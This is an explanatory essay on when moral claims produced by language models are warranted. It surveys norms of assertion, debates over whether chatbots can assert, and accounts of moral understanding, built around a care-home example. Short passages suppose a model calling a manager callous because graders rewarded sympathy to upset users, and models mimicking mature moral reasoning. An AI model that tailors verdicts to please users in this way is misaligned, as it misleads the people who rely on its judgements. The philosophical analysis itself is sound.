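# When moral claims made by AI systems are warranted

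## What it means for a moral claim to be warranted

A moral claim is a claim that an act, a person or an arrangement is right or wrong, kind or cruel, fair or unfair. People expect one another to have grounds for such claims. Someone who calls a neighbour a liar, for example, ought to have a good reason. Philosophers call a claim warranted when the grounds for it are good enough to make asserting it proper, though a warranted claim can still be false. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce moral claims whenever people ask for them. It is unclear whether the standards for a person's moral claims also apply to a model's, and how anyone would check.

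In a hypothetical case, a care home cuts its night staff from four to two, and the manager writes to the residents' families that nothing has changed. Some nights later, two residents go unattended for hours. Someone describes this to a language model and asks for an opinion, and the model answers, "What the manager did was callous and dishonest, and it was wrong."

That answer assumes that the home halved its night staff, that the manager told the families otherwise, and that two residents waited hours for help. Rotas, letters and call-bell logs could confirm or refute each of these claims. The answer also makes factual assumptions that are easier to miss: that the manager made the cut or went along with it, that the manager knew the reassurance was untrue, and that somebody would have come if four people had been on duty. Besides these factual claims, the answer uses the words "callous"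 and "dishonest", which philosophers call thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. "Wrong" is a thin concept, because it expresses condemnation but conveys almost nothing about what the act was like.

One part of the sentence can be warranted when another is not, because grounds for one may not be grounds for the other. If head office imposed the cut and the manager spent weeks fighting it, "callous" looks mistaken, but "dishonest" may still be warranted, since the families read something the manager knew to be untrue. If the only alternative was to close the home and move thirty frail people elsewhere, a person could grant that the letter was dishonest and still hesitate to call the whole affair "wrong".

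### Asserting something, and asserting it properly

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. Questions, wishes and commands about the same subject are different acts. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that a speaker can utter a sentence without asserting it. A relative who says "If the manager had seen the rota, the letter was dishonest" asserts the whole conditional without claiming that the letter was dishonest.

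Asserting also changes what a speaker owes to others. The pragmatist C. S. Peirce held that asserting a claim makes the speaker liable to penalties if it is false, unless they have a good excuse. Writing a century later, Robert Brandom argued that the speaker must defend the claim against legitimate challenges, and that the hearer gains permission to assert whatever follows from it. A relative who says flatly "The manager lied to us", for example, has to be ready for "How do you know?" A speaker who cannot answer a challenge can sometimes pass it on to the person the information came from, and otherwise has to withdraw the claim.

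A norm of assertion states the condition under which a speaker may assert something. Timothy Williamson gave such norms their usual form in 1996: one must assert p only if p has property C, where p is any claim and each theorist specifies C. Under Williamson's own norm, people may assert only what they know. Among the rival norms, the truth norm requires only that the claim be true, the belief norm only that the speaker believe it, and the justification norm only that the speaker have good enough reason to believe it.

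A claim can satisfy some of these norms while breaking others. For example, you have had a cat for years, and when a friend asks whether you keep any pets, you say you have a cat at home. You don't know that thieves have just stolen it. Your answer satisfies the belief and justification norms but breaks the truth and knowledge norms. Under the truth norm, you should have denied having a cat, even though you would have thought you were lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives other examples. Someone who reads the correct time off a clock that stopped days ago at that hour has a true and reasonable belief, but not knowledge. Stella, a teacher who believes in creationism, tells her class that humans evolved from *Homo erectus* because she recognises that the evidence supports it. A lucky hunch can be true without being justified.

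| May the speaker assert it? | Truth norm | Belief norm | Justification norm | Knowledge norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cat | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stopped clock | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stella's lesson | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lucky hunch | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Most people initially judge that the cat owner, the clock reader and Stella all speak properly and that the guesser does not, which matches the justification column. Defenders of the knowledge norm reply that the cat owner broke the rule blamelessly, and that onlookers mistake a good excuse for permission. Their critics answer that if reasonable belief is enough to make an assertion proper, the norm should require only reasonable belief.

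Several observations support the knowledge norm. "It is raining but I don't know that it is raining" sounds absurd, and "How do you know?" is a natural reply to almost any assertion. It also seems improper to tell someone flatly "Your ticket did not win" based only on the odds, however many tickets are in the lottery. The same applies to accusations. Even if an inspector knows that nineteen in twenty care homes that halve their night staff hide it from families, that is a poor basis for telling a particular family that their home's manager lied. A model that had only learned how stories about care homes usually go would have a similarly poor basis for the accusation.

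Psychological experiments have not settled whether assertion requires knowledge or only justification, though some philosophers write as if they had. John Turri holds that knowledge is already known to be the norm of assertion and that looking for counterexamples is misguided. In his 2013 study, participants read about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex among her watches, and most of them denied that she should tell a guest she owns one. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel pointed out in 2019 that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes mistaken, and that "should she say it?" is a different question from "may she say it?" When they changed both features, most participants said she may. Markus Kneer also found a preference for the justification norm in 2017, and again across several cultures in 2021. Alex Wiegmann and Neri Marsili then traced much of the conflict between these results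 to the word "should", which participants had read as asking what would serve Maria's aims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later studies favour the justification norm but do not settle the question.

That makes the justification norm the better working standard for the care-home answer, with two qualifications. First, how much justification is enough may depend on what is at stake. A cook who half remembers making a curry for a vegan dinner may say "There's no cheese in this" to a guest who mildly dislikes cheese, but not to one with a deadly allergy. Calling the manager "dishonest" likewise needs stronger justification when a family is about to report the manager than when a stranger is chatting about the news. Second, some versions of the norm, including Jennifer Lackey's, require only that the claim be rational to believe, which is why Stella passes. A speaker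 with no beliefs at all would not automatically fail that version, but would fail both the belief and knowledge norms.

### Where the idea of warrant comes from, and why warrant is not truth

The phrase "warranted assertibility" comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who made it the goal of inquiry in his *Logic* (1938). In a passage quoted in Boyles's *Dewey's Epistemology* (2006), he preferred it to "belief" and "knowledge" because those words are ambiguous and because the new term points to the inquiry that warrants a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) notes that Dewey's idea of inquiry was broad enough to include cooking and repairing small engines, since both proceed by trying something and seeing whether the result matches expectation. *Warranted Assertibility*, a short account of the term, accordingly bases warrant on both the evidence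 behind a claim and the reliability of the guidance the claim provides, each judged relative to the circumstances.

Warrant in this sense is always provisional. Dewey wrote in *Logic* that "there is no such thing as a final settlement," because each solved problem creates conditions in which new ones arise. He thought people had been slow to learn this where it mattered most, in religion, politics and morals.

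The British philosopher Michael Dummett applied the notion of warrant to the theory of meaning. He objected to the common view that understanding a sentence means knowing what would make it true. For many sentences, such as those about the remote past, nobody may ever be able to tell whether they are true, so it is hard to see how a speaker could display that knowledge. Speakers can, however, display skill in recognising when the evidence entitles them to assert a sentence. Wright (1982), in *Anti-Realist Semantics*, describes understanding on this view as a practical ability to discriminate. In the care home example, a person who understands "callous" can tell which findings about the manager would justify using the word.

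Warrant cannot replace truth, because a moral claim can be warranted and still be false. Suppose a sacked employee forged the manager's letter to the families. Anyone who had read the letter and had no reason to doubt it would be warranted in calling the manager dishonest, but the claim would be false. W. V. Quine complained that Dewey had given up truth for warrant, choosing to "limp along with warranted belief". Hilary Putnam tried to keep the two connected by arguing that truth depends on justification under ideal conditions, not on justification here and now. He later gave this up, partly because nobody can say what the ideal conditions are or verify that they hold. Crispin Wright's "superassertibility", roughly warrant that survives all further scrutiny, is a related idea.

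Another argument for distinguishing warrant from truth starts from disagreement. Two sisters whose father lives in the home might disagree about its manager. One has read the letter. The other attended a meeting where the manager protested against the cut, and came away convinced that the manager was an honest person under pressure. Both are sincere, and each has decent grounds given what she knows. If sincerity and personal warrant were the only standards, neither sister would have made a mistake and they would have nothing to resolve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huw Price argues that people treat such differences as needing resolution because they also hold assertions to a norm of truth.

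### Good grounds, and what a claim actually rests on

Three questions about the model's answer are easily confused: whether it is an assertion, whether good grounds exist for what it expresses, and whether it rests on those grounds. An actor who shouts "That manager was callous!" on stage has asserted nothing, even if the description fits a real manager. A person can also assert something for which excellent grounds exist without relying on them. Suppose an uncle has read the rotas and the letter, but detests all care-home managers and would have called this one dishonest whatever the papers contained. The basis of his claim, meaning the grounds from which it actually arises, is his dislike of managers and not the documents he read.

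Epistemologists distinguish propositional justification (having good reasons available) from doxastic justification (believing for those reasons). Norms of assertion differ on whether this distinction matters. The uncle meets a norm that requires only that the claim be rational for him to believe. He does not meet Mikkel Gerken's version of the justification norm, which requires a speaker to base the assertion on adequate reasons that the speaker could also put into words. He also does not meet a rule from Ishani Maitra and Brian Weatherson, which requires the speaker's attitude to respond properly to the evidence, because his attitude does not respond to it at all.

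Examining a language model's basis for a moral claim means looking at its training, which has two main stages. In the first, engineers feed huge amounts of text from books, websites and other sources to a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token more probable. In novels, court judgments, newspaper columns and forum arguments, people often call one another callous or dishonest, so the network learns which words people use for which kinds of conduct. The second stage, post-training, shapes how the model answers people. Engineers typically train it on sample answers, then have people or other models compare or grade new answers, and adjust the numbers again to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Some developers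 write principles for the graders to apply. When someone asks the finished model the care-home question, it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

The first stage rewards agreement with what people wrote, and the second rewards agreement with what graders liked. Either can differ from what is true or well supported. A model's moral claims could still have a proper basis. Children also learn "callous" from other people's usage, with praise and correction, and many of them grow up able to apply it for good reasons. Changing the facts of the case is a more telling test. The model could be told that the home kept all four staff, that the letter was accurate, and that the residents waited because two carers had collapsed with food poisoning. If it still answers "callous and dishonest", its original answer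 did not rest on the facts. A changed answer is weaker evidence that the original did rest on them, because the model may have reacted to surface features of the wording.

Suppose the person who asked is the daughter of one of the two residents. The practical question for her is whether she may rely on the answer. Sanford Goldberg argues that the norms of assertion explain why people are ordinarily entitled to believe what others tell them. On his account, both sides know that the speaker is held to a demanding standard, and the hearer may refer later challenges back to the speaker. Manuel García-Carpintero goes further and includes the hearer in the norm, so that a speaker may assert something only if doing so puts the audience in a position to know it.

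The daughter has to trust the model more for some parts of its sentence than for others. The staffing figures and the letter came from her, so the model's answer gives her no new reason to believe those details, and if she got them wrong, the model's conclusions lose their support. "Dishonest" and "callous" add conclusions about what the manager knew and cared about. "Wrong" adds a moral judgement, and to rely on it she would need some reason to think the model gets such judgements right. She could have such a reason even if the model asserts nothing, much as people rely on a thermometer. But if the model, like a thermometer, takes no responsibility for what it reports, nobody is obliged to answer when she asks "How do you know?", unless the company that built the model has accepted that responsibility.

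## Arguments over whether a language model can assert anything

If a language model cannot assert, no norm of assertion applies to its answer about the care-home manager, and the daughter has to find out who, if anyone, vouches for that answer. Philosophers who deny that models assert can accept that the output is often true and useful. They hold that asserting also requires something of the speaker, such as a reputation to lose or a readiness to answer for the claim.

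### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that anything capable of assertion must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning that their function is to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it.

A broken thermometer still has a descriptive function, even though its readings are wrong. Butlin and Viebahn hold that a model with only the first stage of training has no such function, because that stage rewards only the prediction of likely text. If most writing about an event repeats a myth, a model that repeats it too has done what its training rewards. Fine-tuning, which is part of post-training, may give a model's outputs a descriptive function when engineers reward answers that are correct or that keep to a set of sources ("groundedness").

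That argument is most convincing where graders can check the answer, as they can for the capital of Chad but not for whether a manager was callous. If graders reward moral answers for being tactful, or for following a company's principles, the model may acquire the function of describing the staffing correctly but not that of applying "wrong" correctly. It could then meet the first requirement for the care-home answer's description of the staffing but not for its moral judgment.

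The requirement of sanction comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with rules, and that people who break the rules face sanctions. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) explain that, on this view, a speaker is open to sanction only if listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users do keep track of which chatbots are reliable. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to this tracking, since human ratings during fine-tuning shape how they answer. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that losing credibility can't be bad for a chatbot, because chatbots have no interests.

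To show why interests matter, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, yet it seems odd to say that pressing the button punishes the thermometer, or that its readings are assertions. Butlin and Viebahn don't fully explain what interests are, but they suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings. They saw little reason to think that the chatbots of the time met either condition.

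Developers and users do things to models that look like sanctions. Suppose the daughter objects that the manager fought the cut, and the model apologises and withdraws "callous". People would stop listening to a colleague who kept withdrawing accusations, and the colleague would mind, but the model answers its next user as it would have anyway. Retraining has a more lasting effect because it changes how the model answers everyone, but recalibrating the thermometer has a lasting effect too. Taking a model off the market seems the most like a punishment. It punishes the company, which loses customers and reputation, but it would punish the model only if the model had some stake in staying in use. A critic might reply that models have interests because training steers them away from answers that graders mark down, but by that reasoning a spam filter that learns from users' corrections has interests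 too.

The condition about interests may still be too strict. Williams and Bayne point out that losing credibility isn't bad for very young children in any robust sense either. Yet a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" may have asserted something.

### Asserting by degrees

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. First, chatbot outputs have a descriptive function, which Butlin and Viebahn also accept. Second, chatbots seem to perform different acts with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings, quoting people and writing fiction. Users worry about a false statement in an answer but not in a story they asked for, and complaints about "hallucination" make sense only if some outputs present things as facts. Third, chatbots behave much as people do after asserting something. They defend and explain what they said, mostly avoid contradicting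 it, and retract it when a user shows that it was mistaken.

Critics object that a system trained on text cannot understand words such as "red" or "sad". Williams and Bayne reply that blind people partly grasp "red" through its connections with other concepts, and that moral concepts such as "wrong" depend less on the senses. Understanding moral concepts mostly requires sensitivity to what follows from what, which models may well have.

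Critics also argue that a speaker needs beliefs and intentions to assert anything. Even liars, who assert what they don't believe, have to be capable of belief. Williams and Bayne cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on two models from Meta's LLaMA family. Marks and Tegmark found directions in the models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. These internal states therefore function at least partly as beliefs do. There is some similar evidence for intentions, since other researchers found internal states that start or stop a task, such as translating into Spanish, across many different inputs.

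Paul Grice's influential account of communication requires still more. A speaker must intend the hearer to believe a claim, to recognise that intention, and to believe the claim partly because of that recognition. Tests in 2023 and 2024 found that models reasoned unreliably about people's minds. But children under three arguably can't form such intentions either, and Williams and Bayne think that a rougher sensitivity to what the listener knows and needs may be enough for a beginner.

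They conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", which have only some of the features of assertion or have them only partly. They think the ability to assert develops gradually, just as a child who takes a few unsteady steps is neither a walker nor a non-walker. They claim only that chatbots and toddlers both fall somewhere in between, not that chatbots are more advanced. The self-recalibrating thermometer isn't even a proto-asserter, because it can only report readings and can't explain them or do anything else with words.

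Mitchell Green and Jan Michel have objected that speech acts don't come in degrees, because someone either makes a promise or a bet or doesn't. That may be true of each act, but it is harder to believe that the ability to assert doesn't come in degrees, since nobody can name the day a child acquired it. The graded view so far seems better than a flat yes or no, but it doesn't give the daughter much to rely on. A mother who hears "Zoo!" from her child has some reason to think that the nursery went to the zoo, but she would ask the staff before complaining about the trip. Williams and Bayne's evidence also comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, and they accept that new findings could change their verdict. Newer models may be better at defending and retracting claims, but that skill alone would not give them anything to lose.

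### Respect and responsibility between speakers

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, rests the case against model assertion on the respect that speakers have for each other. "Discursive respect" is a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly. The argument runs as follows:

1. Cooperative speakers have discursive respect.
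2. Present-day models are incapable of it.
3. So present-day models cannot speak cooperatively.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that people do when an assertion fully succeeds.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day models cannot assert.

Almotahari supports the second step indirectly. When two people work together, respect from one calls for respect from the other, and anyone who accepts it without returning it is free-riding. You owe someone an apology or an explanation if you walk away from them in mid-sentence, but you owe a model nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari infers that the model had no discursive respect for you, because otherwise you would have had to return it. Some users feel they should be polite to chatbots, but Almotahari compares them to players who dislike hurting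 animals in a video game even though they know the animals aren't real.

Almotahari's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that users owe the model nothing to the claim that the model lacks respect. Almotahari grants that an adult can show discursive respect to a small child who owes none in return, because the adult acts as a caretaker and carries the conversation. A defender of model assertion could say that the model likewise carries the conversation, with a user who owes it nothing because it can't be hurt. Almotahari would answer that talk with small children isn't fully cooperative conversation, and that children assert only in a loose, everyday sense. But this answer narrows the conclusion, because it leaves open that models also assert in the everyday sense.

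In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) base their argument on responsibility instead. They follow Brandom, who holds that asserting a claim commits the speaker to other claims and to acting accordingly. Someone who calls an object pure copper, for example, ought to agree that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but shows no sign of leaving. The child hasn't grasped what the words commit a speaker to, so others need not treat the announcement as a real claim.

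On this view, asserting is an action for which the speaker is responsible. Sparrow and Flenady add the widely held premise that machines cannot be morally responsible for anything, and conclude that machines cannot assert. They explain the premise by saying that responsibility involves remorse and punishment, and that nobody could tell remorse from irritation in something without an expressive face and body. They stress that the argument works with any other explanation of the premise too. They call the result a testimony gap, meaning that a machine's output gives people a reason to believe something only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

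Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied Brandom's standard to a real answer. He asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He then pushed the discussion towards morally loaded words and told the model to suppose that a study had contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but in Muhammad's judgement it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". One short answer from one model is weak evidence. It would be easy to run the same check on the care-home answer by telling the model that the manager fought the cut, then seeing whether it takes back "callous" or keeps the word and adds a qualification.

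The best reply to the testimony gap is that a model can respond to norms without owning them, as Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?*. If a model gives Paris as the capital of France, users can infer that Paris is in France, and they can correct the model when it makes a mistake. The model takes part in the practice without treating anything as its own commitment. Leighton also notes that maps and diagrams guide people, and can be right or wrong, without having intentions. A hiker who finds an unsigned map in a hut and checks it against several landmarks has a reason to trust it about the next one. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that the hiker has accepted responsibility for the map. If so, the gap is easier to close than it first appears, but the person relying on the output has to close it by accepting that responsibility.

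Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that other people can always take over responsibility for what a chatbot says. A responsibility gap arises when people would normally hold someone responsible but nobody is a fitting candidate, as some believe happens when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian. Löhr argues that speech creates a special kind of gap because speakers owe something to particular listeners. A neighbour who says that the bank opens on Sundays owes the person who asked a true answer and a good reason for giving it. When a chatbot gives the wrong time for a film, the user complains to the chatbot, and Löhr thinks people cannot make sense of such exchanges without treating the chatbot as the one who owes something. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak, and people lack words for what they do, or the concept of responsibility needs to be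 broadened, and prefers the second option.

A broader concept of assertion would describe these conversations more naturally, but it wouldn't provide anyone who can compensate people harmed by a mistake. If the daughter repeats the accusation and the manager sues her for libel, the model can apologize but can't pay her legal costs.

### The charge of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who does care and tries to hide the truth. In a keynote lecture on chatbots and assertion, Schlangen (2025) listed bullshit in this sense among the common charges against chatbots. Almotahari connects the charge with hallucinations and a training objective that rewards plausible continuations whether or not they are correct.

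This describes the first stage of training better than it does a finished model. Post-training can reward correctness, and Marks and Tegmark's experiment suggests that some models internally distinguish true statements from false ones in a way that affects what they write. Almotahari doubts the charge for a different reason, that it may be too generous. A bullshitter knows how truth ought to govern what people claim and ignores it, so a system that lacks this knowledge isn't a bullshitter.

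The charge is harder to dismiss for moral claims. Suppose graders preferred sympathetic answers, so the model calls the manager callous whenever the person asking is upset. Its verdict would not depend on what the manager did, even if the model has no attitude to truth. The daughter could check for this by presenting the same facts again in a neutral tone.

### Claims to truth, rightness and sincerity

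Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, held that people who talk in order to understand each other claim three things: that what they say is true, that it is right by norms others could accept, and that they mean it. Suppose the daughter tells the manager's employer, "Cutting the staff was callous." The employer can dispute the statement's truth by producing emails in which the manager objected to the cuts. He can dispute its rightness by arguing that no manager could meet the standard she is applying, or its sincerity by suggesting that she only wants a refund. Lying also depends on these expectations, since a lie works only on someone who thinks the speaker is sincere.

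Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that a model's text raises none of these claims in the way a person's speech does. In Habermas's theory, each claim depends on the speaker's relation to the natural world, to a society shared with others, or to the speaker's own inner life. Monti holds that models have none of these relations, because their statements of fact have only a statistical connection with what people wrote, they don't live among others as equals, and they have no feelings to be sincere about. On this account, any claims in their text derive from the people who wrote the training material.

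Monti's argument is weakest on truth. An investigator who has never visited the home and works only from rotas and letters still makes claims about what happened there. A model working from the same documents is not obviously worse placed, and many models now also process images and sound. The argument is stronger on sincerity. If the daughter says she is appalled, her employer or her sister can see whether she acts like it, but a model that produces the same words has no life outside the conversation that anyone could check them against. Monti expects that answers would be easier to question if systems could show which sources influenced them, though the systems still wouldn't share a social world with their questioners.

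People therefore have to do the checking. *AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti 2024) makes those who develop models and those who use and spread their output jointly responsible for disclosing that an AI system wrote it, verifying its claims and settling disputes about them. In the care-home case, somebody would compare the letter with the rotas, and the family, the home and others would have to argue about what managers owe to residents. A person who adopts the model's words can vouch for their own sincerity, though nobody can vouch for the model's. However, each party can easily leave a shared duty to the others, so it matters who has to do what.

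### Who needs the warrant if the model asserts nothing

Even if a model asserts nothing, a person or organisation may assert something through it. Philip Nickel proposed this idea of proxy assertion for machines in 2013, using the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old to buy flour. The child speaks to the shopkeeper, but the father is responsible for the request. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. Because the department implicitly endorses whatever the system issues, the fines count as the department's own statements.

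Williams and Bayne doubt that this explains ordinary chatbot conversations, because nobody plays the father's part when no employee of the developer wrote or read the answer about the manager. They also use a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script only passes on that person's assertion, and a chatbot seems to do more than that. A spokesperson who chooses the words makes their own assertions about what the employer thinks, so a chatbot in that role would need the abilities that critics say it lacks. These are good objections to proxy assertion as a general theory of chatbots, but they matter less where an organisation has openly adopted a system's output, because the organisation is then answerable for the words whatever the system contributed.

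Fintan Mallory suggests instead that chatbot users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who talks. Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots like calculators, although chatbots come much closer to using language as people do. If Mallory is right, the daughter can't treat the answer as someone's word, just as she couldn't treat a line from a novel that way.

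The daughter may still be able to use the model's output as evidence. Almotahari borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, who tells you something, and an indicator, from which you can learn something. A reliable clock is an indicator, since people can learn the time from it even though it asserts nothing. The daughter could check a clock against another clock, but to use the model as an indicator, she would need to know how it performs on similar cases that people have already settled on good grounds.

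Who needs the warrant then depends on what people do with the answer:

| Use of the model's answer | Whose assertion it is | Who needs grounds, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| The daughter reads it in a private chat | Probably nobody's | The daughter, for relying on the model about such cases |
| She copies it into a complaint and signs it | Hers | The daughter, for "callous", "dishonest" and "wrong" |
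| A care inspectorate issues it as an official finding | The inspectorate's | The inspectorate, for every part of the finding |
| A charity for families gives it as advice and promises to stand by it | The charity's | The charity, for every part of the advice |

The developer has never heard of this manager, so it is hard to say that it called the manager callous. But if it advertises the model as a reliable judge of such disputes, it needs grounds for that claim.

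An organisation that adopts a model's output could also require the system to give grounds for its claims. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes that in high-stakes areas an AI system should assert a claim only if it can supply a certificate of entitlement that people can inspect and challenge, and should otherwise answer "Undetermined". Under that rule, the inspectorate's system could report that the letter contradicted the rotas, and attach both. It would have to answer "Undetermined" on "callous" until someone produced evidence of what the manager knew and cared about. It is much less clear what a certificate for "wrong" would contain.

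## What a speaker needs in order to assert a moral claim

Suppose a reliable friend tells you that the local pub is showing tonight's Champions League match. You pass this on to a neighbour, and nobody could object. Now suppose the friend tells you instead that it's immoral to go to that pub, and doesn't say why. Passing that on seems improper, even if your friend is right. Kelp (2020), in *Moral Assertion*, uses these cases to show that three plausible claims can't all be true:

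1. In ordinary cases, people may assert what they know.
2. In ordinary cases, when people assert what they know, their hearers can come to know it too.
3. In ordinary cases, people may not assert a moral claim if their only ground is someone else's word.

If a friend who knows that going to the pub is immoral tells you so, then you know it too. People may assert what they know, which implies that you may tell the neighbour that it is immoral. Yet you may not, because you have only your friend's word for it. A similar difficulty arises for language models, because whatever they have learned about right and wrong comes from other people's text and graders' preferences.

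Kelp rejects the first claim. To defend the second, he supposes that you have worked out for yourself that the pub is immoral because it makes small children wash the dishes. Your friends agree, and you become more confident. That would be unreasonable if other people's word counted for nothing in moral matters. If it counts for something, Kelp sees no reason in principle why it couldn't provide knowledge. He also imagines that someone calls to say an acquaintance has done something deeply immoral, and the line goes dead before you hear the details. You now know that the acquaintance did something immoral, but not why it was immoral.

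Greater certainty wouldn't solve the problem. Kelp thinks that even if an infallible oracle had condemned the pub, it would still be odd to tell others the pub was bad without being able to say what was wrong with it. He concludes that asserting a moral claim requires moral understanding, which means grasping why the claim is true.

### What moral assertion is for

Kelp supports this conclusion with an argument about functions. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts pumped blood, this benefited the animals that had them, and the benefit explains why hearts still exist. Functions also set standards. A heart is good if it is disposed to pump blood in normal conditions, and it works properly if it beats the way hearts did when they acquired that function.

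Products that people trade can have functions in the same sense. A café keeps making coffee because customers enjoy it and pay for it. Kelp treats assertion as a similar exchange, in which speakers make claims and hearers believe them in return. Hearers keep believing because assertions generally give them knowledge. On this view, the function of assertion is to give knowledge, and speakers do as they should when they assert what they know.

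Kelp thinks knowledge alone wouldn't keep this exchange going for moral claims. If someone told him that the pub was immoral and gave no reason, he wouldn't believe it, and he expects most people wouldn't either. Speakers who weren't believed would eventually stop making moral claims. But when speakers mention the children washing dishes, hearers believe them and understand why the pub is immoral. Kelp infers that the function of moral assertion is to produce this understanding, so a speaker should assert a moral claim out of moral understanding and give the explanation.

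The argument depends on how hearers behave, and Kelp's evidence is mainly his own reaction. In his phone call example, the hearer believes the caller without hearing a reason, which seems to be a counterexample. The hearer may trust that a reason was coming, but people also believe a colleague who says only "He treats his staff badly." Kelp grants that hearers may be justified in believing unexplained moral claims, but says they want more than justified belief. That concession weakens the argument, because hearers who want more may still accept unexplained claims.

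### Explaining with and without understanding

Simion (2018), in *The Explanation Proffering Norm of Moral Assertion*, also holds that moral assertion serves to produce understanding, but she derives a different norm. On her view, people may assert a moral claim only if they know it and accompany it with an explanation that suits the context. How much they need to explain depends on what the hearer already knows, how controversial the claim is, how much is at stake and how urgent the situation is. Someone who shouts "Don't kill!" to stop a murder needn't explain anything. But if Eleanor, who has never thought about the ethics of eating meat, asks a friend about it, a friend who tells her it's wrong should also give a reason, such as that animals are living beings who deserve equal respect, so that Eleanor can think it through.

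Simion doesn't require speakers to understand the explanation. A speaker who doesn't understand it can still pass it on to a hearer who does. Many people also understand a subject but explain it badly, which is why societies spend so much on training teachers.

Max Lewis replied in *The Norm of Moral Assertion* (2019) that explaining is neither the only nor the most reliable way to produce understanding. A speaker could instead ask questions that help the hearer work out the answer. *Moral Deference, Moral Assertion, and Pragmatics* (Lewis 2020) gives the example of Michael, a slave owner's son in the American South before the Civil War, who has come to understand why slavery is wrong. During an argument, he tells his father that it clearly is wrong without explaining why, yet he seems fully entitled to say so. Lewis adds that Simion's norm requires speakers to know a great deal about their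 audience to choose a suitable explanation.

Under Lewis's norm, a speaker has to meet the ordinary norm of assertion because they understand why the claim is true, and has to be able to explain it to a morally mature person, but needn't actually do so. Kelp answers that Michael did in effect give an explanation, because the reasons why slavery is wrong were all around him and his father. This reply keeps the requirement to explain but makes it much easier to satisfy. Simion could give the same reply, since her norm already adjusts to context.

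The bigger disagreement is about speakers who know a claim is true and recite a good explanation without understanding it. Simion's norm permits them to assert the claim, while Kelp's and Lewis's norms forbid it. Lewis argues that such speakers mislead their audience. Someone who says "The letter was wrong because it hid a danger" gives the impression that they used the fact that it hid a danger to conclude that it was wrong. That impression is false if they accepted the whole sentence on someone else's word.

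Kelp considers a child who has heard that people shouldn't buy from the corner shop because its owner is racist, and repeats this without understanding it. The child's assertion seems fine. Kelp explains why by comparing the child to a barista who ignores the café's procedure but happens to make a good cup of coffee. The assertion is good because it is apt to give hearers understanding, even though the child hasn't done what speakers should do.

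Kelp says the same of a secret moral nihilist, who doesn't believe that anything is right or wrong but thinks the evidence favours the opposite view. Like Stella, the creationist who teaches evolution, the nihilist asserts what the evidence supports and explains it well. She doesn't know that her moral claims are true, because she doesn't believe them, but her listeners can still come to understand them. Kelp uses this case to argue against Simion that if speakers need only what it takes to produce understanding in others, they don't need knowledge either.

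For someone listening to a fluent explainer, the quality of the assertion may matter more than whether the speaker followed the rules. But when a person explains a claim well, that is also some evidence that they have thought about the matter. It would not be evidence if the speaker could defend the opposite verdict just as fluently, and language models may be speakers of this kind. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, proposes the hypothesis of "moral ventriloquism", that models learn from alignment training how mature moral reasoning sounds without having developed it. If that is right, Simion's requirement of an explanation does little to protect hearers from mistaken verdicts, and that protection must come almost entirely from her requirement of knowledge.

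### Moral understanding as a set of abilities

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives an account of understanding that is definite enough to test. To understand why a moral claim is true, a person has to judge correctly both that it is true and what makes it true, and must also have six abilities. Suppose the care-home manager's letter was wrong because it hid a danger from the residents' families. The abilities would then look like this:

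| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow an inspector's account of why the letter was wrong |
| Explain it in one's own words | Say what was wrong with the letter without repeating the inspector's phrases |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Conclude from the hidden danger that sending the letter was wrong |
| Draw the right conclusion in a similar case | Judge a nursery that hides a broken fire alarm from parents |
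| Give the reason when told the conclusion | Point to the hidden danger, not to the letter's bad spelling |
| Give the right reason in a similar case | Explain what the nursery did wrong |

Someone who has memorised the inspector's explanation may know why the letter was wrong but not what to think about the nursery. Hills compares moral understanding to knowing how to swim or ride a bicycle, which people learn through practice and usually can't learn from being told.

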